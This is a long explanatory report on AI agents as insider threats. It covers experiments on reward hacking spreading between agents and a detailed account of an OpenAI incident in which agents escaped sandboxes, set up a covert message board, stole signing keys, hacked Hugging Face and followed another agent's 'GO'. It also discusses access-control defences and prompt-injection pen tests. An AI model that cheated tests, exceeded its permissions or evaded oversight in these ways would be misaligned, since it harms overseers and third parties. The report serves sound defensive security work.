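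Nadella calls agents insiders, but many of the controls he recommends resemble those that Shlegeris associates with outsiders. He wants "strong, deterministic system design" around the model, and he cites a principle from the 1970s that a program must not be able to bypass or tamper with whatever enforces its permissions. He is wary of relying on models to watch each other, since a company could have one opaque system inside another and a third watching both. He also says no model should be responsible for verifying its own work. His essay doesn't explain how fixed controls would catch an agent that misuses a permission it needs, the case that worries Shlegeris most.

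### What doesn't carry over from human insiders

An engineer who steals data risks losing their career and possibly their freedom. Agents have nothing comparable at stake, and commenters on Shlegeris's post disagreed about how much this matters. One pointed out that a company can replace a model that performs badly, much as it can fire a person. Another replied that if one of a hundred developers keeps pushing insecure code, the company can fire that developer and lose 1% of its team, but if one of a hundred agents running on the same model does so, any fix has to apply to all hundred. A company will hesitate to withdraw the model that does most of its work.

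A company that exposes one spy learns little about any others, but if it catches a model that secretly pursues its own aims, which Redwood Research calls a schemer, it can run follow-up experiments on that model, and the results may apply to every copy. It can also erase an agent's memory and test it repeatedly with staged opportunities to misbehave, which a human suspect would soon recognize.

Concern for their reputation makes people more careful even when they mean no harm, and most people dislike letting their team down. Needing a colleague's sign-off also slows an engineer down, and the colleague fills gaps in the engineer's knowledge. One of Shlegeris's commenters argued that companies rely on these pressures when they give staff broad permissions, and that agents shouldn't get the same permissions because they act fast and face no social consequences.

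The usual warning signs are missing too. Graves (2026), in *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial*, notes that models don't betray anyone for money, ideology or ego. Investigators caught Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, partly by looking into his finances, and a model has none. *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a 2025 commentary by Paul Martin and Sarah Mercer for the British defense institute RUSI, expects AI insiders to be harder to find than human ones.

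The human standard isn't high, though. Martin and Mercer write that many personnel security practices have little solid evidence behind them, and Ames passed his polygraph tests. A company also has access to its models that no employer has to its staff. It can control what an agent reads, whereas a human spy can go home and plan with accomplices. Graves observes that a company can also pause and copy a model and partly inspect its internal activity. She recommends rechecking models periodically, as agencies do with cleared officers, rather than trusting them indefinitely after one test.

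People's independence from one another is probably the hardest thing to replace. Review and joint approval work because a dishonest engineer's colleagues are usually honest. Redwood Research considers it very unlikely that even a tenth of a company's employees are spies. If a tenth were, two reviewers chosen at random would both be spies only about one time in a hundred. This calculation doesn't hold for copies of one model, because a model that is scheming in one place may well be scheming in another. A second copy therefore adds much less protection than a second person would. A commenter on Shlegeris's post wrote that your accountant and your electrician would struggle to agree on a plan to cheat you, but would find it much easier if they shared a brain.

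### How cheating spreads from one agent to another

Agents can also lose their independence by reading each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments at Harvard Business School, with designs and predictions fixed in advance. The experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it worked.

Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct solution would fail. Agents were told not to use tricks to get past the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't finish. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote code to pass the faulty test anyway. This is reward hacking, or earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

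When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file that showed each teammate's previous code and labeled it accepted or rejected. Among agents who saw an accepted cheat in the file, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Adding a one-line notice that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

Even without an example to copy, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated when Vaid told them only that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. The label seems to work partly as permission, and agents often gave it as their reason for cheating. A teammate's cheat also shows an agent how to pass the test, which would explain why many agents copied cheats that the file labeled as rejected.

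In one experiment, an agent running on the same model reviewed the submissions and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. This suggests that copies of a model don't automatically approve each other's cheating, at least when the cheating is ordinary and one copy is assigned to find it. A model with hidden aims might behave very differently as a reviewer. Cheating also spread despite the reviews, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the file cheated too.

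Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw its six neighbors' latest code without any labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Across the networks, the cheating rate was 44% among agents who had a cheating neighbor and 2% among the others. This comparison is weaker evidence than the team experiments, because after the first round the agents' own behavior determined who had a cheating neighbor. When planted honest agents posted warnings that the test was faulty, cheating reached only 12%.

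Warnings worked much less well once the system had accepted a cheat. In a team experiment, 82% of warned agents cheated when a shared file labeled the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label. For an AI developer, the obvious equivalent of the shared file is the code repository, where merged code has passed review and every later agent can read it.

These results may not hold for other models or other kinds of work. The first 14 experiments all used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat. Other OpenAI models also copied accepted cheats, but Claude Opus 5.5 never did, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw one. Vaid also didn't test whether agents copy security violations such as stealing a key, which is not the same as special-casing a test.

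The habit also weakened when a new agent took over. Vaid gave agents a second problem, with an empty file, in the same conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those whose first file had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. A company that starts a new agent for each task may avoid much of this carryover, as long as the new agent doesn't read the old record.

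## The July 2026 OpenAI incident

Between May and July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI repeatedly bypassed barriers in the company's research systems, and hundreds of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On August 26, OpenAI published a technical report on the incident, and METR and Redwood Research published an independent study of the agents' behavior. These two publications make the incident the best-documented case of agents gaining unauthorized access.

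These agents were attempting training tasks and cybersecurity tests, not doing engineering work for OpenAI's staff. OpenAI had given them little more than a container to work in and a place to install software from. They gained control, which OpenAI had not granted, of the package store, the host machines and an internal cluster.

### The intended design

OpenAI gave each task its own container, with ordinary tools such as a command line and Python. Separate network rules limited what the container could connect to. Some tasks had no internet access, while others could read web pages through a cache that OpenAI controlled centrally.

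OpenAI did not want containers to install libraries directly from public package sites, so it ran its own package store using JFrog's Artifactory. The containers could connect to the store, and the store could connect to the internet to download packages. A container with no internet access could therefore connect to a machine that had it. Many tasks also logged in to the store with the same credential.

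OpenAI meant most agents to work alone, according to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary it published alongside the technical report. The table lists the boundaries this design depended on and the date each is first known to have failed.

| Boundary | What it should have prevented | First known failure |
|---|---|---|
| Separation between agents | Agents on different tasks exchanging information | May 12 |
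| Network limit | Agents without internet access getting online | May 26 |
| Administration of the package store | Agents changing the store instead of only fetching from it | June 26 |
| Host machine | Code in a sandbox controlling the machine beneath it | July 9 |
| Internal cluster | Agents controlling a group of machines and reading its secrets | July 19 |

The tests that led to the break-in came from ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks based on real software vulnerabilities. In each task, an agent must exploit a given flaw in a target program and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Researchers at UC Berkeley and three other institutions designed the benchmark, with feedback from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*).

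OpenAI ran these tests without the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber activity, because it wanted to measure everything the models could do. The sandbox therefore had to contain agents assigned to break into software.

### How the agents began to communicate and got online

On May 8, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent in a training run an impossible spreadsheet task. The task depended on Google Drive files that the agent had no way to open. The agent tried to get online through the package store and failed, but it left a file there. Four days later, another agent was missing a different file. It guessed that agents elsewhere might have a copy and left a note in the store asking for it. From May 13, other agents found notes like this and added their own, using the store as a message board.

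The agents could build the board without exploiting any flaw. The shared credential let them write to the store, and they could read what others had written there. OpenAI had granted that permission without foreseeing this use. A shared service connects all the containers that can write to it, even if they are otherwise isolated from each other.

The network limit failed on May 26, when agents got the package store to make internet requests for them. They relied partly on information from the board. The agents no longer needed direct connections from the containers, which OpenAI's rules still blocked.

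On the same day, more than six weeks before the July break-in, OpenAI agents in an unrelated project went online through the web cache. They found six credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public, and used them on the site to create a repository and set up a relay for further web traffic. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the break-in.

Around this time, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access.

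### Control of the package store

On June 26, agents in an ExploitGym run exploited an unknown flaw in the package store to gain administrator access. One of them created its own account so that the access would outlast its task. By June 29, agents could run commands on the store itself.

On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning of OpenAI's internal research network. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym and recognized that agents were using the package store as a message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation.

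The agents kept using the store so heavily that it crashed late on July 4. When responders investigated the outage the next day, they found the unauthorized account and other signs that an intruder had administrator control. They took the store offline and revoked the agents' credentials. By July 6, OpenAI had rebuilt the store, removed the shared credential from new tasks and reported the flaw to JFrog. The rebuild erased the message board as a side effect.

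OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7. Six minutes after midnight UTC, agents were on the internet again.

### Why the warnings did not stop the tests

OpenAI staff had noticed the message board at least twice before the outage, in late May and on June 27, but according to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July incident did not know that the board existed or why it mattered. They thought the problem was a compromised server and repaired it on that basis.

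The repair did not remove the reasons agents had attacked the server. The agents launched on July 7 still had tasks they could not solve, and they could still connect to a package store. OpenAI also points out that the model behind most of the later activity had trained while the first message board existed. Erasing the board did not erase what the model had learned about using one.

OpenAI does not explain why it let the evaluation continue on June 27. A test of hacking skill is expected to produce traffic that looks like hacking, so a responder who traces an alert to one may well be reassured. But each ExploitGym agent had its own target program, and OpenAI's internal network was not part of the exercise.

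The technical report concedes that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI's summary, published the same day, uses "should have".

### The break-in at Hugging Face

On July 8, agents found a new way to leave messages in the rebuilt store. The next day, two agents independently gained root access, meaning full control, on the virtual machines that contained their sandboxes. One of them tried to go online from there, but OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked it. The agent then got online through the package store. Defense in depth had worked to the extent that the network controls blocked the agent after the host boundary failed, but the store provided a way around both layers.

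On July 10, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. Agents then combined these with flaws in Hugging Face's own systems, and on July 11 they obtained credentials for its live systems and began running commands on its servers. In less than 13 hours, they went from a single server process to administrator-level access across several clusters.

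By the time the break-in ended on July 13, agents had run code on 41 Hugging Face servers, taken full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. Along the way, they also took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing service, and stored stolen credentials in a user's account on another service that OpenAI does not name.

Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. It had also reported the attack to the police, according to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026). On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents might have been responsible until July 20, while following up a separate alert about its internal systems.

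### The activity against OpenAI's own systems

The technical report treats the agents' actions against OpenAI's infrastructure as a separate chain of events that did not contribute to the Hugging Face break-in. It puts the start of this chain at July 9, while OpenAI's summary puts it at July 13.

On July 9, an agent placed its own version of a trusted software image in the package store. If OpenAI had later started the agent's target program from that image, the agent would have controlled the program and could have completed its task. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine ran the agent's version. Anyone who can change the contents of a shared package store may be able to run code on every machine that installs from it.

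On July 13, agents stole the key that the store uses to sign the tokens it issues. The store accepts any token with a valid signature, so agents used the key to issue themselves an administrator's token. OpenAI describes this theft as part of the Hugging Face chain, but it probably also made one of the later internal compromises possible.

On July 19, agents running on a different internal model found signing-key material that earlier agents had left in the store, in an area that anyone on the network could read without logging in. The new agents used it to create an administrator credential, which the store accepted. Their model was from the same family as Astra, which OpenAI was preparing to release. Neither of the models in the Hugging Face break-in was involved in this run.

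Deleting unauthorized accounts does not stop someone who holds a signing key, because they can make new credentials at any time. The defender has to replace the key and delete whatever the intruders left behind. OpenAI had done neither by July 19, presumably because it had not yet discovered the theft.

In another run that day, agents used a recently published Linux flaw to escape from a container and take full control of the host machine. Agents also gained administrator control of an internal cluster. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

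That tool had raised an alert at 12:03 UTC about unusual activity by accounts connected with the package store. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents read the secrets at 14:43 and took control of the host machine at 15:59. The most serious internal failures therefore came hours after the alert, while the tests were still running.

### The scale of the collaboration

The best evidence about how the agents worked together is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They studied the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' chains of thought.

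OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July tests. About 1,200 of them used the main board between July 8 and July 13, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. Most of the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

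Three hours after the first message on the board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. More than 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board when the attack began later joined the attack.

Agents divided up the work. One agent gave out hundreds of assignments, and recipients often passed parts of their assignments to other agents. In a random sample of 30 transcripts, nine agents had received work from this coordinator, directly or through others. Agents developed rules for pausing and vetoing actions. On July 13, after one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. Others agreed to experiments that could ruin their own chance of finishing a task, because the results might help the group.

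Most of this effort was unnecessary. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that an automated scorer would also check whether they had obtained the flag in the intended way, so they spent days trying to fool that check. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting their flags.

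That search led the agents to Hugging Face, where they hoped to find out how the scorer worked. METR had an AI model classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The model found that 97 were interested in the scorer or its code, and that 89 of them were also looking for solutions or earlier transcripts. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications closely, but the results suggest that the popular account of agents stealing the answers is incomplete.

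Many agents recognized that the attack was outside their task. One gave its reason for continuing as "task impossible, peers doing it". A few refused to take part, and one vetoed a proposal to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this social engineering. At most six agents considered alerting a human, and none did.

METR's conclusions have several limits, most of which METR states in its report. OpenAI restricted the study to seven questions about the period from June 26 to July 13. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as July 7 to 13, the days METR concentrated on. The investigators saw only one transcript from before the store's rebuild. The scope excluded the earlier training incidents, the activity of July 19 and the quality of OpenAI's response. METR did not see OpenAI's technical report before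 publication and did not check its claims.

The transcripts were also far too long for three people to read, so METR relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. That model had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it misrepresented some of what it read. About 7% of the transcripts contained tool results that agents had faked, apparently as small experiments. OpenAI could redact non-public information, although METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important beyond what the report marks. METR also acknowledges that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its drafting choices.

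These problems affect some findings more than others. The message count comes from the board's own records and is probably close to right. The account of the agents' motives depends much more on GPT-5.6 Sol's interpretation.

### The causes OpenAI found

OpenAI identifies four patterns behind the agents' behavior: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorized communication, and a tendency to adopt goals from other agents.

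The clearest evidence comes from the tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved before the incident. These made up 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22%, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to use the board when OpenAI allowed them more reasoning. An agent that was stuck had a reason to look for another way, and a large reasoning budget gave it time to find one.

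The number of unsolved tasks does not show how many are impossible, because a model can fail a task that is possible or solve one that is impossible in the intended way. METR cites an estimate from ExploitGym's creators that 30 to 40% of the targets cannot be exploited through the specified flaw. That would be at least 269 tasks, well above the 198 unsolved ones. Both figures could be right if models obtained some flags by other routes, since OpenAI's scoring accepted a correct flag however the agent got it.

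OpenAI also found that training had rewarded some of the same behavior. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It broke into the environment where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward. Such probing became more common over part of a training run that contributed to the main model. The overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed fairly constant, but serious forms, such as passing data to other agents, increased sharply. OpenAI thinks agents learned the habit from exercises in which they were supposed to cooperate through a tool OpenAI had provided.

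The tendency to adopt other agents' goals resembles prompt injection, except that the text comes from another agent. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because its task did not cover them. Another agent then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorization and continued, although the second agent had no more authority than the first.

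The tests also lacked protections that OpenAI uses in its products, including standing instructions to stay within bounds. In preliminary experiments after the incident, adding the production instructions and harness made the model up to 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym.

OpenAI reached these conclusions by searching old training runs with monitors it had improved using lessons from the incident. This is a reasonable way to find problems, but it cannot establish how much each one contributed. For example, OpenAI does not report rerunning the July tests without the unsolved tasks to see whether a message board still appeared. The origins of the behavior in training were also outside the scope of METR's study.

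### A security failure or an alignment failure

On July 21, OpenAI (2026) disclosed the break-in as a "security incident". In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, a page it has since updated, OpenAI says it first saw the event mainly as a security issue but now attributes it to models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks".

Outside commentators also disagreed. *The Hugging Face Incident*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, mentions experts who thought OpenAI had botched the test environment, since a perfect one would presumably have contained the AI. The essay argues that this misses the point and that a misaligned AI had gone rogue. In *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, thezvi accepts both the misalignment and the infrastructure failures but also sees a "colossal failure of supervision and procedure".

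The experts who blamed the environment have a good case. Many tasks shared a credential, agents could read each other's traces in the package store, and the store could connect to the internet. These would be weaknesses even with an ordinary model. OpenAI has since removed the store from this environment.

However, the events of early July suggest repairs alone would not have been enough. OpenAI fixed the flaw that had given agents administrator control, removed the shared credential and restricted what agents could ask the store to do. Within three days of the rebuild, agents had got online by other means and created a new message board. They were still looking for a way out because their tasks gave them a reason to, and did not treat the test's limits as a reason to stop.

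Better-behaved models might not have been enough either. If a hundredfold reduction had applied to the 1,200 agents on the board, about a dozen would have remained. This estimate is rough because OpenAI measured attacks on infrastructure, not use of the board. But a single agent started the main board, and any agent that read it could use what the others had discovered.

The scale of the break-in was new, but OpenAI had seen most of the behavior behind it before. This makes it hard to accept OpenAI's description of the incident as an outlier that resulted from a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. According to OpenAI's own timeline, impossible tasks had already led agents to the package store in May, during training runs unrelated to ExploitGym. GPT-5.6 Sol joined the attack in July, and a third model regained administrator access on July 19.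 Several OpenAI researchers also told METR that the models involved had tended to create unauthorized message boards since at least May.

The criticism of OpenAI's supervision is also justified. On June 27, responders knew that agents were using the package store to communicate and to reach other systems. They could have stopped the evaluation that day without a better sandbox or model.

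## Dividing privileges among agents, people and services

The agents in OpenAI's July tests needed the package store only to fetch software, but many of them shared a credential that also let them write to it. Advice on avoiding this kind of mismatch goes back at least to 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out eight design principles for protection mechanisms, two of which concern how to divide permissions.

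Under least privilege, every program and every user should operate "using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This limits the damage from an accident or error. It also shortens investigations, because fewer programs could have misused any given permission. The military's "need to know" rule is an example.

Under separation of privilege, a mechanism needs two keys to unlock it. Different people or programs can hold the keys, so no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to unlock it. Banks often protect safe-deposit boxes this way, and a nuclear weapon fires only if two people give the correct command.

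*Confusion of Separation of Privilege and Least Privilege*, a post from CERIAS, a security research center at Purdue University, points out that people often confuse the two principles. OpenSSH, a program for remote logins, had a "privilege separation" option that split the program into compartments with few permissions each. This is least privilege applied to the parts of a program rather than separation of privilege, because no two parts have to agree before anything happens. Engineers now use "privilege separation" for both arrangements, to mean dividing permissions so that no account or component can do serious harm alone.

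An agent can satisfy least privilege, with no more access than its job requires, and still be dangerous. If its only permission is to change one file, and that file controls how the company's next model trains, the agent could do serious harm unless someone else has to approve the change. But a two-person rule does little to protect model weights if either person's everyday account can turn the rule off.

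### A separate identity for each agent

Saltzer and Schroeder call whatever receives permissions a "principal" and describe it as the "unit of accountability" in a computer system. If 500 agents use the same token, they are one principal. The logs record all their actions under one name, so an investigator has to work out from other evidence which agent did what.

Revoking the token to cut off one of the 500 agents would also stop the other 499, so a responder with only weak evidence against one agent has a reason to wait. Shared tokens also tend to have too many permissions, since each must cover whatever its most demanding user needs.

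A company can give each agent run its own identity and record who started it and why. One identity per model would not be enough, because thousands of agents may run on the same model. Subagents need identities too. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends that a subagent never receive broader authority than its part of the task requires.

Most agents also act on someone's behalf. Goel discusses on-behalf-of tokens, which let an agent use a user's permissions but not exceed them. With such a token, a company-wide assistant can't retrieve source code for a user who isn't allowed to read it. This prevents one kind of confused deputy attack but doesn't guarantee least privilege, because an agent acting for a senior engineer could still have all of that engineer's access.

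Existing login standards don't fit agents well. They assume that an application behaves predictably and acts for a single person or machine, according to *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI developers. The forum lists identity management for agents as an open problem.

### Credentials limited to one task

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends tying an agent's permissions to its current task instead of a lasting identity, and requiring explicit authorization to expand them. The company can still identify the agent in its logs as the agent's permissions change between tasks.

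*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* applies least privilege at five levels: the tools an agent can see, whether the current step needs the chosen tool, the object or recipient the tool acts on, how much data the tool returns, and the authority the agent passes to subagents. When an agent repairs a training job, for example, the restart tool could accept only the failing job's number, and the log reader could remove any keys before returning text to the agent.

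A short-lived credential limits how long a thief can use it. It also partly settles a problem Saltzer and Schroeder raised about revocation. An owner who withdraws access immediately may disrupt someone's work, but letting that person finish may expose sensitive data. By setting an expiry time, the owner makes this choice in advance, although a credential that expires halfway through a repair could leave the job in a worse state.

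The Frontier Model Forum uses "adaptive least privilege" to mean granting permissions only when a task needs them and revoking them immediately afterward. It considers the approach promising, especially for risky deployments, but notes that it is awkward for recurring tasks. For example, an agent that checks the same training run every hour would need a new grant each time.

Agents don't reliably limit themselves to the privileges they need. In 4 of 10 runs in Goel's experiment, the agent used a command line for work that required only reading and writing files. Removing the command line prevented this. Successful runs fell from seven to six, but with so few runs, that drop could be chance. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) cites a larger benchmark, ToolPrivBench, in which models often chose a more powerful tool than they needed,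 especially after temporary failures. Such failures are common on training clusters, so the service that issues the credentials has to set the limit.

### Splitting dangerous actions among several people

Companies have long divided sensitive work so that no one can complete a harmful action alone, a practice called separation of duties. Google Cloud's *Separation of duties* gives the example of encryption keys, where the people who create and delete keys should not also use them to decrypt data. The equivalent rule for code is that whoever writes a change can't also approve it.

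An agent that writes code needs an account that can propose changes but not merge them. A person, or at least a different model, should approve the changes, because a second copy of the same model adds little independence.

The most dangerous actions may need more than one approver. The Frontier Model Forum's *Foundational Security Practices* recommends "quorum-based access", in which two or more privileged administrators must cooperate on security-critical tasks. It also recommends least privilege, separation of duties, encrypted weights, and logins that resist phishing and don't rely on permanent credentials. The forum based the list on its member firms' publications and discussions with their security experts, so it is a reasonable guide to what large developers consider standard.

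The brief is much less useful as a guide to what any one company does. It calls for controls on access to model weights but doesn't specify how many people should approve that access, or which firms already require two. Each company also has to decide which tasks count as security-critical. Obvious candidates would be copying weights out of storage, replacing a signing key, changing the monitoring system and giving an agent new permissions.

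A sign-off rule also fails if the agent can approve its own requests, as it might be able to when it runs on an engineer's laptop under the engineer's login. Phishing-resistant logins can help if each approval requires the engineer to touch a physical security key, which the agent can't do.

People can also approve an action without understanding it. The forum's brief on agents recommends human confirmation for high-stakes or irreversible actions, but warns that users who click through requests may create only an "illusion of oversight". It adds that reviewing each output becomes impractical when many agents work in parallel.

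In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) report a related weakness in a commercial product, one of two proprietary agent systems that their team at IBM Research attacked in 2025 to find flaws. The product was an assistant that fixed bugs reported on GitHub, a site for sharing code. A developer started it by tagging a bug report, and the team that built it told the testers that tagging a report meant consenting to anything the agent then did.

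However, the developer saw a formatted page, while the agent read the underlying text, which could contain instructions that the page didn't display, so the developer had approved something different from what the agent received. Approval is more informative if it comes after the agent has chosen an action and the approver can see its details, such as the exact code change or the destination of a file.

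### Tools that permit only listed operations

A company can also avoid giving agents general-purpose access to a system. Saltzer and Schroeder describe a "protected subsystem", a set of programs and data that outside programs can use only through specified entry points. An administrative tool for agents can work the same way. The agent gets operations such as "read this job's log" and "restart this job" instead of a command line on the cluster. The program behind the tool keeps the credential and checks each request.

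IBM's testers got around the restrictions on the GitHub assistant's command line, which had a list of approved commands and a further list of banned options. Some of the approved commands could start other programs, so the testers could run whatever they liked. The defender needed to restrict what the commands could do as well as which ones could be called by name.

The assistant's own environment had too many privileges too. Someone with permission only to read a repository and report bugs could use the assistant to run code on the company's servers. From there, Eykholt and colleagues could reach cloud storage containing copies of other repositories that used the assistant. The other product, a platform for building agents, ran users' code in containers that held security certificates and internal service addresses and did not restrict outgoing traffic.

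The GitHub assistant's team had relied partly on its existing cloud infrastructure, which had logging and monitoring. The monitoring didn't flag the malicious activity because it came from trusted internal services rather than outside addresses. AI developers should expect the same problem, since their agents also work from inside. However, two products tested in 2025 are too few to show how common these weaknesses are. The testers also saw the source code of at least one product, though they say this only made their work faster.

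### Keeping the rules out of the agent's reach

A limit on an agent works only if the agent can't change it. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) compares a model to an untrusted user of an operating system. The agent's tools correspond to the requests a user's programs make, and its harness to the kernel, the core of the operating system, which grants or refuses them. The kernel runs with more privilege than the user's programs, so a misbehaving program normally can't change the kernel's rules.

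Pirch and colleagues studied four open-source assistants and found that none had this separation for files, because each enforced file permissions at the same privilege level at which it processed incoming text. They then tried 16 attacks on each assistant, using the recommended settings in most cases, and counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts.

| Assistant | Design | Successful attacks | Attacks that did not apply |
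|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Popular general-purpose assistant | 16 | 0 |
| NemoClaw | OpenClaw running inside a sandbox | 11 | 0 |
| IronClaw | Rewritten with security as a main goal | 7 | 4 |
| Nanobot | Deliberately small program | 7 | 1 |

NemoClaw is the most informative comparison because it runs the same assistant as OpenClaw. The attack that collected stored credentials worked on OpenClaw but failed on NemoClaw, which keeps credentials where the assistant can't directly read them. NemoClaw still let one user obtain another user's data, as did the other three. Its sandbox separates the assistant from the host computer, but the assistant still handles every user's data with the same privileges inside the sandbox.

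The study excluded coding agents because their environments are usually more tightly controlled. Its success rates are therefore weak evidence about the agents that AI developers use internally, but the comparison with operating systems still applies. A company that stores an agent's permission rules in a file the agent can edit lets the agent change its own permissions.

### One repair under three arrangements

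Suppose a training job starts crashing after an upgrade because of a fault in code that many teams share. An agent has to read the logs, find the fault, write a fix, test it and get it into the code repository. Suppose also that an attacker has taken control of the agent through text planted in a library's documentation.

In the simplest arrangement, the agent uses the engineer's own login, and the attacker gains all of its permissions.

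In a more careful arrangement, the agent gets its own credential, which expires after four hours. The agent can read the shared code and this job's logs, run tests on one machine, and merge a fix. The attacker can no longer open the weight storage or stop other teams' jobs. The permission to merge is still dangerous, because other teams' jobs will soon run whatever the agent adds to the shared code, and malicious code could use those jobs' credentials.

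Splitting the roles deals with much of that danger. The agent can only propose the fix, an engineer who didn't start the task approves it, and a separate service merges it.

| | Engineer's own login | Credential limited to the task | Split roles with human approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a compromised agent can read | Everything the engineer can, perhaps including weights and stored keys | The shared code and this job's logs | The shared code and this job's logs |
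| What it can change | Any job or data the engineer can, and the shared code | The test machine and the shared code | The test machine and its own proposal |
| How the company cuts it off | Revokes the engineer's login, which also stops the engineer's work | Revokes one credential and reverses any merged change | Revokes one credential and rejects the proposal |
| What becomes slower | Only the investigation afterward | Any search beyond this job, because it needs a new grant | Any wider search, and every merge, because it waits for a reviewer |

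A busy human reviewer may approve a fix that contains something harmful. A company that can't have people review everything could require human review for code that trains models, monitors agents or handles credentials, and accept automated review elsewhere.

The narrow credential would have been a serious obstacle in Anthropic's real incident, in which the agent had to compare many failing jobs. A developer could instead let the agent read the logs of all the failing jobs but restart only one. That would speed up the search without letting a compromised agent disrupt everyone's work. Reading the logs still carries some risk because they may contain keys.

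### How a build pipeline enlarges a small permission

Splitting the roles protects the shared code only if the proposed fix doesn't run somewhere important before the engineer reads it. Most companies have a build and release pipeline, a set of programs that automatically test, package and install new code. These programs often start as soon as someone proposes a change, and they need their own credentials.

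Goel calls such pipelines "privilege amplification mechanisms". An agent may work in a tight sandbox with permission only to edit a script and start the pipeline. If the pipeline runs that script with credentials for live systems, the agent effectively gains the access those credentials give. The agent may also find tokens in the pipeline's logs. A chain of automatic steps could also release a change without the approval a person would have needed.

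The arrangement in the repair example therefore needs two pipelines, or one with two separate stages. The stage that tests unapproved code should have no valuable credentials, and the stage that releases code should start only after approval. The approval rule must also cover the files that define the pipeline. Otherwise, an agent could propose a change to the pipeline and have it take effect before anyone approved it.

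*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a study that found excess permissions in 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows (automated pipelines). That figure doesn't show how AI developers configure their own pipelines, or how harmful the extra permissions were.

Simple checks may help prevent leaks. In Goel's experiment, checking pipeline scripts against a policy stopped every leak and shortened the runs, because the agent made fewer exploratory tool calls. Goel wrote both the scripts and the check, so a real attacker would be harder to stop.

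### Whether anyone can state an agent's permissions in advance

A common objection is that many tasks, such as debugging, are too open-ended for anyone to list the permissions they need in advance. Overly strict rules will make agents fail, and frustrated staff will then bypass the rules.

The objection is weakest for tools, because they do roughly the same thing each time. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) generated access policies for 296 popular Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers, which are programs that give agents tools. Each policy lists what a server may use, such as files, the network or particular settings, much as a phone app declares its permissions. A language model read each server's code and documentation and drafted the policy five times, and a stronger model combined the drafts.

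Bühler and colleagues' main result, that 80.9% of the policies were correct, is based on only 21 developers' decisions. They sent policies to the developers of 96 servers, and 74% didn't answer. Of those who did, 17 accepted the policy, 4 rejected it and 4 were still discussing it, so the percentage excludes them. One developer objected that the policy let the server read every setting in its environment when it needed only a few.

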